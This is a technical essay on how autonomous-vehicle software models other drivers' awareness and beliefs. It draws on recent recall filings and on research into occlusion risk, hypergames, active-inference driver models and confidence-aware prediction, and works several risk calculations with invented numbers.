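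In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also examine the causes of the later incidents. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported finishing the update. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

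Most of the incidents came after the update, but this does not show whether the remedy reduced their rate, because the period after the update was longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while schools were open for roughly eight months between the update and the query. If vehicles had passed buses at a constant rate throughout, about four-fifths of the incidents would have come after the update. Waymo's remedy clearly did not end the problem, but NHTSA has not yet established how many of the later passings involved a misjudgement about the bus.

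### What each recall can be evidence for

The table sorts the four cases by the error that fits best, although only Zoox names its error in these terms.

| | What the software predicted or judged | What the other party did | What the company changed | Closest kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2022 | The oncoming car will turn right | Went straight on | Prediction, "in various ways" | Wrong about intent |
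| Zoox, 2025 | The creeping car will enter the lane | Stopped | Unspecified software update | Too confident |
| Waymo, 2025 | The Waymo vehicle may be impeding the bus | Stayed stopped with its signals on | Staying stopped now takes priority | Wrong about what the other expects, or about intent |
| Avride, 2026 | Not reported | In one crash, a truck kept straight on | Limits on lane changes | Possibly too confident |

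None of these companies reports whether its software represented another person's beliefs. Waymo's reference to "intended behavior" comes closest, but intent is not belief, and engineers often use the phrase to mean a forecast of movement. The filings also contain no testimony from the other drivers. Cruise quotes the police on the oncoming driver's speed, but not on what the driver had seen or was trying to do.

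The cases are also a selected group. Cruise filed its report partly because the regulator wanted it to. According to the company's own version of the filing, NHTSA suggested a recall notice as the way to inform the public (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2022). The investigation of Waymo began with media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). On 24 November, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask about its software fix and whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up times (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. Some school buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing vehicles, so a similar mistake beside an ordinary parked bus would have been much less likely to be noticed.

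Correct readings and harmless misreadings rarely lead to a recall, so crash counts are a poor measure of how accurate a model is. Suppose one company's software misreads one creeping driver in 1,000, and one misreading in 100 ends in a crash. Another company's software misreads only one driver in 100,000, but every misreading ends in a crash. Both have one crash per 100,000 encounters, although the first model is wrong 100 times as often. The number of recalled vehicles doesn't measure accuracy either. Each company that issued a recall put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100 per cent, but that figure counts every vehicle that ran the faulty software, whether or not it misread anyone.

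NHTSA can ask for more than the recall form requires. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and for video of each incident along with the vehicle's planned path and the paths it had predicted for other road users. With the number of encounters, investigators could calculate how often Waymo vehicles passed school buses illegally. The predicted paths would let them separate incidents in which the software misjudged the bus's movements from those in which it predicted them correctly but drove on.

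## How risk estimates change when the belief model is wrong

Recall filings describe individual crashes but rarely report how many drivers the software encountered and how many it judged correctly. To estimate how much misjudging drivers' beliefs adds to collision risk, engineers need to know how often other drivers are unaware of the ego vehicle, how often the belief model fails to detect this, and how often each combination of driver awareness and model estimate ends in a crash.

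### Adding up the risk

Let $b$ stand for what the other driver believes and $m$ for what the ego vehicle's model represents her as believing. The probability of a crash in one encounter is

$$P(\text{crash}) = \sum_b \sum_m P(b)\,P(m \mid b)\,P(\text{crash} \mid b, m)$$

If she is either aware or unaware of the ego vehicle, and the model represents her as one or the other, the sum has four terms. The numbers below are invented to show how the terms compare, and are much too high for real traffic.

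Suppose 5 per cent of drivers waiting at side roads are unaware of the ego vehicle. If the model recognises an unaware driver, the ego vehicle slows down and the probability of a crash is 0.01. If the model misses her, the probability is 0.2. With an aware driver it is 0.0001, whatever the model represents. A model that recognises every unaware driver gives

$$0.05 \times 0.01 + 0.95 \times 0.0001 = 0.000595$$

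and a model that misses one unaware driver in ten gives

$$0.05 \times (0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.2) + 0.95 \times 0.0001 = 0.001545$$

| Unaware drivers the model misses | All drivers the model is right about | Probability of a crash per encounter | Compared with perfect recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.000595 | 1 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 0.001545 | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 98.5% | 0.003445 | 5.8 times |
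| All | 95% | 0.010095 | 17 times |

The second column assumes that the model never mistakes an aware driver for an unaware one. Because most drivers are aware, a model can miss 30 per cent of the unaware ones and still classify 98.5 per cent of all drivers correctly. A designer who reports only that overall figure would hide a nearly sixfold increase in risk. Each extra percentage point in the share of unaware drivers missed adds 0.000095 to the risk, as much as all the aware drivers contribute.

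Engineers cannot tell from a crash rate alone which term is responsible. If 14.6 per cent of drivers were unaware and the model recognised every one of them, the total would also be about 0.001545. Engineers who saw only that total might try to improve the belief model even though it was already perfect.

The example also treats false alarms as harmless. In traffic, a vehicle that brakes for a driver who was going to wait may be hit from behind, so the probability for aware drivers should depend on the model's output too.

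### Misses that cluster where something blocks the view

The miss rate in this calculation is the share of unaware drivers that the model misses. Averaging the rate over junctions or encounters can give a very different figure, because unaware drivers are not spread evenly across them.

Suppose that something blocks the other driver's view in one encounter in ten. At those junctions 23 per cent of drivers are unaware of the ego vehicle, compared with 3 per cent elsewhere, so the overall share is still 5 per cent. The model misses 55 per cent of unaware drivers where the view is blocked and 5 per cent where it is clear. Overall it misses 28 per cent of unaware drivers, because nearly half of them are at the blocked junctions. Averaging the two miss rates over all encounters would give only 10 per cent. The risk is 0.003255, more than twice what it would be if the model missed 10 per cent of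 unaware drivers at every junction.

A miss may also be more dangerous at a blocked junction, because the vehicles come into view of each other late. If the probability of a crash after a miss is 0.4 there instead of 0.2, the risk with clustered misses rises to 0.005785, compared with 0.002005 when misses are spread evenly.

Whether misses cluster this way depends on the planner's design. A planner that models every driver as seeing what the ego vehicle sees will miss the driver behind the van almost every time. A planner that relies on her car's movements will also do badly, because the van may hide most of them until she pulls out. Hamlet and Crane's filter checks the line of sight and treats a driver with a blocked view as unaware, so its misses would cluster at junctions with a clear view, among drivers who could have looked but did not.

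*I Know You Can't See Me* (Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2021) cites a US government survey of crash causes in which 7.8 per cent of intersection collisions happened because a driver decided to turn with an obstructed view.

### Hypergames, level by level

Hypergame theory describes situations in which the players see different games, such as when a van hides the ego vehicle from a waiting driver. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) credits Peter Bennett with introducing the theory in 1977. *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979) applied it to decisions in the oil shipping business.

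An ordinary game $G = (N, A, U)$ consists of the players $N$, the actions $A$ open to them, and the value $U$ that each player puts on each outcome. A hypergame lets these differ from one player's point of view to another's, and its levels describe how much the players know about the differences:

- *Level 0.* Everyone plays the same game, so $H^0 = G$. The driver and the ego vehicle each know that the other is there.
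- *Level 1.* Each player $i$ has its own game $G_i$ and takes it to be the only one, so $H^1 = \{G_1, \dots, G_N\}$. Her game leaves out the ego vehicle. In the ego vehicle's game, she knows that it is coming.
- *Level 2.* At least one player realises that others may be playing different games. Now $H^2 = \{H^1_1, \dots, H^1_N\}$, where $H^1_i$ is player $i$'s account of all the games. The ego vehicle can represent that it does not appear in hers.
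- *Level 3.* A player also models what others think the games are. Suppose she has seen the ego vehicle reflected in a shop window. She may work out that it takes her to be unaware, expect it to brake, and pull out.

A level-2 hypergame therefore requires a second-order belief. Hypergame levels are separate from the levels in level-k reasoning. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at level 3 because studies of strategic reasoning suggest that people rarely go deeper.

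A player's understanding of the game can omit something real, include something that does not exist, or distort something. Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate omission with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know that scissors is allowed. That player can reason flawlessly and still face a move they thought was impossible, which hypergame theorists call *strategic surprise*. The ego vehicle is this kind of surprise to the driver who pulls out from behind a van.

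In *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared planning at levels 1 and 2. They simulated one human driver and three autonomous cars on a two-lane motorway. One of the autonomous cars was trying to move into the driver's lane. The driver could see all three cars but recognised only their general driving styles, such as a preference for steady speed or for comfort. She therefore planned around a typical car of each style, but the actual cars behaved somewhat differently.

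With the level-2 method, the autonomous cars inferred the driver's preferences and simulated the game as she saw it. Every manoeuvre succeeded, meaning that all the cars reached their destinations without breaking a constraint such as the minimum separation. In 1,000 runs without the method, the success rate was low even when the cars' estimate of her preferences was nearly correct, because they did not represent her simplified picture of them. An accurate estimate of a driver's preferences may therefore be of little help to a planner if its model of her beliefs about the other cars is wrong.

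The simulation's setup favoured the level-2 method. The cars learned the simulated driver's preferences from a recording of the whole manoeuvre, then replayed the manoeuvre from the start using those preferences. A car that meets a stranger on the road has no such recording. The simulated driver also used exactly the simplified model of other cars that the method assumed, and the cars knew where she was heading.

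### The cost of a blocked view

Hypergames began as a tool for analysing conflicts after the event. Of 380 publications that Trencsenyi and colleagues found, 49 used them in a way that could guide an agent's own decisions, most often in cybersecurity. Kahn and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, are among the few who have applied them to traffic. (They are a different group from Khan and colleagues, who developed the level-2 inverse games.)

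The Waterloo researchers wanted to test game-theoretic planners in the situations most likely to make them fail, so they searched for scenes in which assuming that every vehicle knows about all the others leads to a crash. They focused on *dynamic occlusion*, in which one vehicle blocks the view from another. Unlike a building, the blocking vehicle does not appear on a map, and it may block the view for only a moment.

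The researchers describe each scene at three levels. At level 0, vehicles do not block anyone's view. At level 1, drivers ignore whatever they cannot see. At level 2, a driver knows that something may be hidden and allows for it. They assume that one vehicle, such as the autonomous vehicle under test, reasons at level 2 and all the human drivers around it reason at level 1.

Their *dynamic occlusion risk*, or DOR, is the difference between two predicted outcomes:

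$$\mathrm{DOR} = S\big(\sigma^*(X_t, H^0)\big) - S\Big(\prod_i \sigma_i(\hat{X}^i_t, G^1_i)\Big)$$

Here $X_t$ is the state of all the vehicles at time $t$, and $\hat{X}^i_t$ is the part of it that vehicle $i$ can see. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the movements that solve a game, and $S$ scores their safety by the smallest gap between vehicles. The calculation has three steps:

1. Solve the game in which everybody sees everybody, and measure the smallest gap.
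2. For each vehicle, remove the others it cannot see, solve the game that remains, and keep only that vehicle's own movements.
3. Put these movements together, measure the smallest gap again, and subtract it from the first.

Suppose a driver is waiting to turn left behind a van that is also turning left and hides an oncoming car. If both drivers could see each other, she would wait and the smallest gap between their cars would be 8 metres. If she follows the van and hits the oncoming car, the gap is zero and the DOR is 8 metres. If she would wait for the van to clear the junction anyway, the blocked view makes no difference and the DOR is zero.

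The DOR therefore measures how much the blocked view reduces safety, not how dangerous the scene is. If two cars would have passed 1 metre apart in full view but collide because neither sees the other, the DOR is only 1 metre. If the blocked view shrinks their gap from 10 metres to 5, the DOR is 5 metres, though they do not collide. The DOR also does not measure how often such scenes occur. It helps to estimate what happens when a driver is unaware of another vehicle, but $P(b)$ in the risk formula has to come from another source.

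### Eighty simulated collisions

Kahn and colleagues started with recordings of more than 3,500 vehicles at a busy Canadian junction. They selected left turns across oncoming traffic and right turns without a protected signal, along with the vehicles whose paths might conflict with the turning car. They then tried placing one extra vehicle at many points along the lanes, keeping it a realistic distance from the others and drawing its speed from the recorded range. They kept the scenes in which the extra vehicle blocked one driver's view of another vehicle.

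A program traced lines of sight across a grid to decide what each driver could see, and counted a vehicle as hidden if fewer than three lines reached it. Nearby vehicles received more lines than distant ones, as a rough model of attention. The program then solved the games, with each driver planning up to six seconds ahead. The researchers discarded collisions in which the hidden vehicle came into view immediately, so that a driver could avoid the collision with an emergency manoeuvre.

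| | Recorded traffic only | With an added vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a blocked view | 1,534 | 105,914 |
| Scenes that led to a simulated collision | 2 | 80 |
| Collisions per 1,000 scenes | 1.3 | 0.8 |

All 82 collisions are simulated, including the two in the left-hand column, which came from running recorded scenes forward. The researchers report the increase from 2 to 80 as a gain of 4,000 per cent. The bottom row, calculated from their figures, shows that the increase came from having more scenes with a blocked view. Adding vehicles produced 69 times as many of these scenes, but each was no more likely to end in a collision than before. The apparent fall in the collision rate per scene may be chance, because the recorded scenes produced only two collisions. The method is still useful because engineers can generate 100,000 scenes on a computer much faster than they can film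 them.

The 80 collisions were also more varied and took place across much more of the junction. Of these, 53 were head-on, 21 were at an angle, 4 were sideswipes and 2 were rear-end collisions. All but two involved left turns.

In 69 of the 80 cases, a driver followed a left-turning vehicle through the junction without being able to see past it. Kahn and colleagues call this "tagging on" and point to footage of real crashes that happened the same way. The driver may feel safe because the vehicle in front is crossing safely, but the gap in oncoming traffic may be long enough for only one vehicle.

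The two vehicles came into view of each other 0.5 to 3 seconds before impact, with a mean of 1.65 seconds. Drivers take 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to respond on average, which at the mean leaves 0.15 to 0.35 seconds to brake or swerve. Even a car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, slows by less than 3 metres per second (about 6 mph) in that time. The collisions were therefore severe. The researchers graded them by closing speed, and the results leaned towards the top class, which begins at 10.3 metres per second (23 mph).

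### Drivers who allow for what they cannot see

This method's main weakness is its assumption that human drivers ignore hidden space. Many drivers wait until the van has gone, or edge forward until they can see past it. Kahn and colleagues call their setting "simple and challenging", and it is a sensible choice for finding scenes where a planner might fail. But if only one driver in ten follows a van blindly, a forecast that assumes every driver does so overstates this part of the risk tenfold.

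The Waterloo model also leaves out drivers' memory. It removes a vehicle from a driver's game while the vehicle is hidden from her, even if she saw it a second earlier. A real driver would usually expect the vehicle to still be approaching, though she might be wrong about its position.

*Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) offers a simple way to represent such outdated beliefs. In its model, drivers who look away, for example at a phone, picture every other car continuing at the speed it had when they last saw it. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second and starts to brake at 3 metres per second squared just as the driver looks down. After two seconds, she believes the car is 6 metres further ahead than it is and still travelling at 15 metres per second, although it has slowed to 9. A belief model that recorded only whether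 she knew about the car would correctly record that she did, but would still underestimate the danger.

When the view is clear, the Waterloo method makes the opposite error by assuming that drivers notice everything they can see, except that they pay less attention to distant vehicles. The 80 collisions therefore include no driver who looked towards an oncoming car in plain view and failed to notice it. The method probably exaggerates the danger of blocked views and leaves out much of the danger from inattention, so engineers cannot use the number of collisions it finds as a crash rate.

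### Simulating a false belief before a crash

To estimate how often false beliefs lead to crashes, engineers need simulated drivers whose caution around areas they can't see depends on what they believe is there. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023), by a team from Waymo and two universities, describes one such model. It is based on *active inference*, a theory from computational neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it expects and prefers.

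The simulated driver compares possible plans $\pi$ for the next four seconds and chooses the one with the lowest *expected free energy*:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\log P(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(s,o \mid \pi)}\,D_{KL}\big[Q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)\big]$$

The first expectation is high if the plan is likely to lead to observations $o$ that the driver prefers, such as driving at the speed limit without a conflict. The second measures how much she expects the observations to change her beliefs $Q$ about the state of the road, $s$. A plan can therefore be attractive because it makes progress, gives her a better view, or does both.

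In the main example, the driver approaches a large parked vehicle at 10 metres per second (22 mph). A pedestrian may be hidden behind it, and the true probability of this is 20 per cent. The researchers varied what the driver believed and whether she could move sideways in her lane:

| | She gives the pedestrian a probability of 20 per cent | She is certain nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| She can only drive straight | She slows down, then speeds up once she can see | She keeps her speed |
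| She can also move sideways | She slows down and moves left, which gives her a clear view about a second earlier | She keeps her speed and her position |

Her preferences are the same in both columns, so the difference in behaviour comes entirely from her belief. The formula also explains why a driver who is wrongly certain that nobody is there does not look for evidence to the contrary. She expects no observation to change her mind, so moving left has no informational value for her. Engström and colleagues compare her with novice drivers, who have not yet learned what to expect, and with drunk drivers.

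No pedestrian was present in any of these runs, so the simulations show careless driving but no crashes. An engineer could add a pedestrian in one run in five, vary the driver's belief, and count collisions. But it would be difficult to decide how many real drivers hold each belief. Engström and colleagues chose the model's settings by hand, and their simulations do not provide that number.

A later version has more support from human behaviour. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) adds limits on the simulated driver's perception and on how quickly she can plan and move her foot between pedals. She also expects others to follow the rules of the road, but less strongly once she sees somebody break them.

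In one test, the researchers compared the model with the first responses of 26 people in a driving simulator. The driver had a green light, and another car turned right into her lane. Both the model and the people often collided with the other car when it turned without stopping, but usually avoided it when it stopped first and then pulled out. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones, although the researchers had not adjusted it to fit this experiment.

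The researchers then removed parts of the model one at a time. When the simulated driver no longer expected others to follow the rules, she reacted sooner at the junction and avoided nearly every collision. This suggests that the false belief "that car will give way" contributed to the crashes. But letting the driver change her plan without waiting for evidence to build up also prevented the collisions, and so did removing her uncertainty about where the turning car would go. In this model, the false belief causes a crash only when the driver is also slow to change her plan and unsure where the other car will go.

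The expectation is also useful most of the time. Without it, the simulated driver was unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic. She also reacted slightly later when an oncoming car swerved into her lane, because she often predicted that it would cross the lane and leave the road before reaching her. In the hardest version of the swerving test, the full model collided in 82 per cent of runs. Letting it consider ten times as many plans reduced this to 52 per cent, with no change to its expectations about the other driver.

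If people respond late to a car that breaks a rule, they may also respond late to an autonomous vehicle that stops in the road for a driver who was going to wait. The model cannot yet simulate the rest of such an encounter, because the other vehicle follows a fixed path and does not react. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) continues this work with 128 simulations of each of two scenarios, half with a driver who follows the rules and half with one who does not. Including both is important for estimating risk because drivers' expectations about others are usually right.

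### What safety forecasts leave out

Forecasters use simulations to predict how many crashes autonomous vehicles will prevent. In *Machines meet humans on the social road*, Liu (2024) argues that many of these forecasts assume a machine is a better driver without human weaknesses. They predict large benefits, but he writes that they "often overlook or oversimplify" how people and autonomous vehicles interact. Liu contrasts this assumption with the view that human and machine drivers are different and incompatible, and so may respond to each other in unexpected ways.

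Liu cites what he calls initial evidence from surveys, driving simulators, test tracks, public roads and crash records that some drivers behave aggressively towards autonomous vehicles or exploit them. Others may pick up bad habits from the vehicles, or take risks because they find it harder to join traffic that includes them. His list does not show how common any of these problems is.

Exploitation is a particular problem for the calculation at the start of this section, which assumed that a driver who has seen the ego vehicle is almost harmless. Suppose 2 per cent of aware drivers pull out on purpose because they expect an autonomous vehicle to brake, and each has a 0.01 probability of a crash. Even if the model perfectly recognises who has seen the vehicle, the total risk rises from 0.000595 to about 0.00078, an increase of nearly a third, because the model does not represent what these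 drivers believe the vehicle will do.

A forecast based on recordings of human traffic will probably miss how people behave around a car known to give way, because nobody in those recordings was dealing with one. It may also miss failures that involve no crash, such as the deadlocks in Khan and colleagues' simulated lane changes.

### One fleet, one error

Human drivers misjudge one another in different ways. One overlooks cyclists and another misreads lorries, so one driver may notice what another has missed. Autonomous vehicles that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place.

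Suppose ten vehicles, one after another, each meet an unaware driver at the same junction. If each vehicle has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing the driver, the earlier figures give a probability of about 25 per cent that at least one of them crashes. If instead all ten run software that misses every unaware driver at one junction in ten and none at the others, the probability of at least one crash is 89 per cent at the bad junction and about 10 per cent at each of the others. Averaged over all the junctions, the expected number of crashes is the same in both cases, but the shared error concentrates crashes at the bad junction.

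Connected vehicles can come to share an error they did not start with. In the lane-change simulations by Chen and colleagues, three autonomous cars exchange information continuously, and the researchers assume that they all have the same understanding of the human driver. The cars can coordinate around her when that understanding is correct, but when it is wrong, all three plan for the same mistaken prediction, and none has a different estimate that might reveal the mistake.

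An error shared across a fleet is easier to correct once engineers find it, because one update can reach every car, as it did after the Zoox crash in Las Vegas. Shared errors also make a good safety record harder to interpret. Statistical estimates of crash rates usually treat encounters as independent, but a thousand cars that pass the same open junction every day face nearly the same situation each time. If few of their routes include a parked van beside a side road, even millions of miles without a crash are weak evidence of how the fleet will behave when it encounters one.

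## Planning that allows for a wrong belief model

If a planner treats its model of another driver as certain, any error in the model will affect its driving. Engineers can reduce that risk without making the model more accurate. The planner can check how well the model fits the other driver's behavior and leave more room when the fit is poor, or it can prepare for several possibilities at once. The vehicle can also try to change what the other driver believes.

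### Estimating confidence from surprises

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a common model of imperfect choice. A person in state $x$ takes action $u$ with probability

$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

Here $Q(x,u)$ is how good the action is for her, according to the robot's model of what she wants. If $\beta$ is zero, every action is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, nearly all the probability moves to the best action. Researchers traditionally interpret $\beta$ as the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as *model confidence*, a running estimate of how well the model explains what she is doing. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is rational, but her path looks irrational under a model that does not include the spill.

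The robot re-estimates $\beta$ with Bayes' rule after each movement, choosing among about ten candidate values. The side road gives a simple example with two candidate values and invented numbers. Suppose that in the ego vehicle's model the waiting driver has seen it, so waiting is worth 0 to her and moving forward is worth −2. The planner initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to $\beta = 2$ and 0.1 to $\beta = 0.1$, and then she moves forward.

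| | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she moves forward in any one time step | 0.018 | 0.450 |
| Probability of this $\beta$ at the start | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability after she moves forward once | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Probability after she moves forward twice | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The third row comes from

$$P(\beta = 0.1 \mid \text{forward}) = \frac{0.450 \times 0.1}{0.450 \times 0.1 + 0.018 \times 0.9} \approx 0.74$$

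After one surprising movement, the predicted probability that she will move forward in the next time step rises from 6 to 34 per cent. Over several time steps, a low $\beta$ spreads her predicted positions across a wider area. Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any point on a path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1 per cent, so the wider spread makes the robot keep further away from her.

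Losing confidence in a belief model does not correct it. However often the driver departs from the planner's forecast, the predicted probability that she will move forward never exceeds 45 per cent, because a $\beta$ of 0.1 makes her choice close to a coin toss. Hamlet and Crane's filter would instead infer that she had not seen the ego vehicle and predict that she would pull out. The difference hardly affects the decision to brake, but the low-confidence forecast also allows for her stopping again, a possibility that Zoox's software underestimated before the Las Vegas crash. It can also cover behaviour that none of the designer's hypotheses describes.

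The researchers tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people in three settings, replaying the walks while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. When people walked straight to a goal in the quadcopter's model, estimating $\beta$ made little difference. When they walked around a spill missing from the model, the quadcopter that estimated $\beta$ kept farther from them and reached its destination sooner than quadcopters with $\beta$ fixed at 10 or 0.05. When they headed for a goal missing from the model, all three quadcopters kept similar distances, but the one that estimated $\beta$ arrived several seconds sooner.

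These people could not react to the quadcopter, because their movements were prerecorded. The model also assumes that people ignore the robot, and it represents where they are going, not what they believe. Engineers could apply the same update to a belief model, since the update needs only a probability for each possible action.

### Reachable sets that grow when the model fits badly

A *reachable set* contains every state an agent could reach within assumed limits. For example, a stationary car that can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared could be anywhere in the next 13.5 metres after three seconds. If the planner uses a model of the driver to lower that limit to 0.5, the distance shrinks to 2.25 metres. The smaller set leaves the autonomous vehicle more room to drive, but relying on it is safe only if the other car stays within the lower limit.

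Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, work backwards from collisions to find the set of all arrangements of two cars from which the human driver could cause a collision within two seconds, however well the robot car responded. A *safety monitor* takes control from the planner when the cars reach the edge of this set. If the monitor allows for everything the human's car can physically do, it often interrupts harmless manoeuvres.

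The researchers shrink the set by adding a game-theoretic model of the human driver. In the model, she is either a leader, who expects the robot car to adapt to her, or a follower, who adapts to it. The monitor estimates her role and $\beta$ together from her recent driving, and ignores future movements that are very unlikely under the model. If her driving fits neither role, $\beta$ falls, many more movements become plausible, and the set grows back towards the worst case.

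For a simulated roundabout, the table gives the number of time steps in which the monitor overrode the planner and the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Simulated human driver | Worst-case monitor | Game model with confidence | Game model without confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | 23.3 steps, 0% | 4.7 steps, 0% | Not reported |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 steps, 0% | 7.3 steps, 0% | Not reported |
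| Distracted, holding speed and steering constant | 42.1 steps, 0% | 41.7 steps, 0% | 11.3 steps, 25% |

When the driver was distracted, which the model did not account for, the robot car collided in 25 per cent of runs without the confidence estimate and in none with it. The monitor without the estimate intervened far less because it kept ruling out movements that the driver then made. When the driver behaved as the model predicted, the confidence-aware monitor intervened about 80 per cent less than the worst-case monitor, and the robot car's reward, a measure of how well it met its driving objectives, was 28 per cent higher.

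The main comparisons used 20 runs each, so zero collisions in a comparison does not rule out a substantial collision rate. A system that collides in 14 per cent of runs would complete 20 independent runs without a collision about one time in 20.

Another test shows that a confidence estimate cannot make up for a poor model. Tian and colleagues kept the estimate but replaced the game with a model in which people ignore the robot car. With a cooperative driver, this version intervened in 24.7 steps, slightly more than the worst-case monitor. The driver made room for the robot car, which did not fit the model, so confidence in it fell even though she was easy to predict. A belief model that wrongly treats drivers as unaware of the ego vehicle could cause the same unnecessary caution.

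The researchers also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real cars. Their monitor flagged fewer encounters as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, but it still flagged some that human drivers had handled without it. Because the cars followed their recorded paths, the test measures how cautious the monitor is but can't show whether it would have prevented a crash.

### Widening the forecasts of a learned predictor

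Many learned predictors have no explicit $Q$, so engineers cannot apply Fisac and colleagues' formula directly. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) instead adjust the uncertainty in the predictor's output. They use Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts a driver's acceleration and steering as bell curves. The method divides the variance of each curve by $\beta$, which can range from 1 (full confidence) to 0.03. At 0.03, the standard deviation is nearly six times as large as at 1. A second network, trained in advance, converts the widened forecast into the set of places the other car could reach in three seconds. Checking for collisions against this set takes about 4 milliseconds.

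The researchers chose two unusual scenes from 1,000 recorded ones. In the first, a stationary car makes a U-turn from the right-hand lane. In the second, a driver moves off from a stop sign although the ego vehicle, approaching at 21 metres per second (47 mph), has the right of way. The cars around that driver stay behind the line, and Trajectron++ uses their behaviour as evidence that she will too.

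| | Distance to the stop line when the planner detects the danger, with confidence | Without confidence |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52 metres; stops in time, braking at 4.2 m/s² | 10 metres; collides despite braking at 10 m/s² |
| Failure to yield at a stop sign | 48 metres; stops in time, braking at 4.6 m/s² | 6 metres; collides despite maximum braking |

In both scenes, the confidence estimate gained the ego vehicle about two seconds. But Nakamura and Bansal set the lower limit of 0.03 by hand so that the vehicle drove safely in these two scenes without being too cautious, and they do not report how often it would have braked unnecessarily in the other scenes. The method also does not protect against the worst case. At full confidence, the reachable set covers only the middle 7.5 per cent of each forecast of acceleration or steering, and even the widened range used at the lowest confidence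 covers only about 41 per cent of the original forecast.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, tested a real robot that takes into account how confident it is in its model of people when predicting their movements. It drove at up to 1.1 metres per second around a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with as many as five people walking in it. Earlier systems of this kind had handled at most two people and moved slowly because their predictions took too long. By running thousands of particles in parallel on a graphics processor, the robot could update its forecast for one person about 125 times a second.

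At first the robot was too cautious, because the predicted positions of several people filled most of the free floor. The researchers fixed this by ruling out fast walking for anyone who appeared on camera to be standing still. This may leave the robot less prepared for somebody who sets off suddenly. The researchers still saw near-misses, though they do not report how many, and attribute them to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behavior. People also adjusted their paths in response to the robot, and the model did not account for this.

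*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method for road driving in simulations based on recorded traffic. The planner starts with a learned forecast for each nearby car and adjusts it with a game-theoretic model of how the cars will respond to one another. For each car, a confidence estimate compares how well the original and adjusted forecasts have matched the car's movement. The planner relies less on the game-theoretic model when the original forecast has matched better.

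Adding the estimate improved the time-to-collision score, especially in 30 difficult lane-change scenes where learned models drove the surrounding cars. It had no consistent effect on the other scores. This confidence is relative, so it can be high when both forecasts are wrong. If the adjusted forecast misses a car's position by three metres and the original misses by four, confidence in the game rises. Lu and colleagues' version would more likely lose confidence, because its $\beta$ is low when the model's best actions fit badly, whether or not a rival model fits better.

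### When the surprise comes too late

A confidence estimate falls only when behaviour departs from the forecast. One driver may be stopped because she is looking the other way and has not seen the ego vehicle, while another has seen it and is waiting for it to pass. As long as neither moves, a model that assumes both have seen the vehicle will fit their behaviour perfectly, so the confidence estimate will not fall even though the model is wrong about the first driver.

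Worse, waiting counts as evidence for the wrong model. In the worked example, suppose the two values of $\beta$ start out equally likely and the unaware driver stands still for ten time steps. The probability of the high value rises to 99.7 per cent. When she then moves forward, the predicted probability that she will continue in the next step is only 5 per cent. After she moves forward again, it rises to 30 per cent. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by giving old evidence less weight. Between observations, they let the probabilities of the two values drift back towards equality.

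Two time steps may be only a fifth of a second, but sensors need longer to detect that a car has started to move. A car accelerating at 1 metre per second squared moves half a centimetre in the first tenth of a second and 12.5 centimetres in half a second. In that half-second, an ego vehicle travelling at 30 mph covers 6.7 metres. A blocked view leaves even less time. In the collisions Kahn and colleagues simulated, the vehicles came into view of each other an average of 1.65 seconds before impact, and until then there was no observed behaviour to compare with a forecast.

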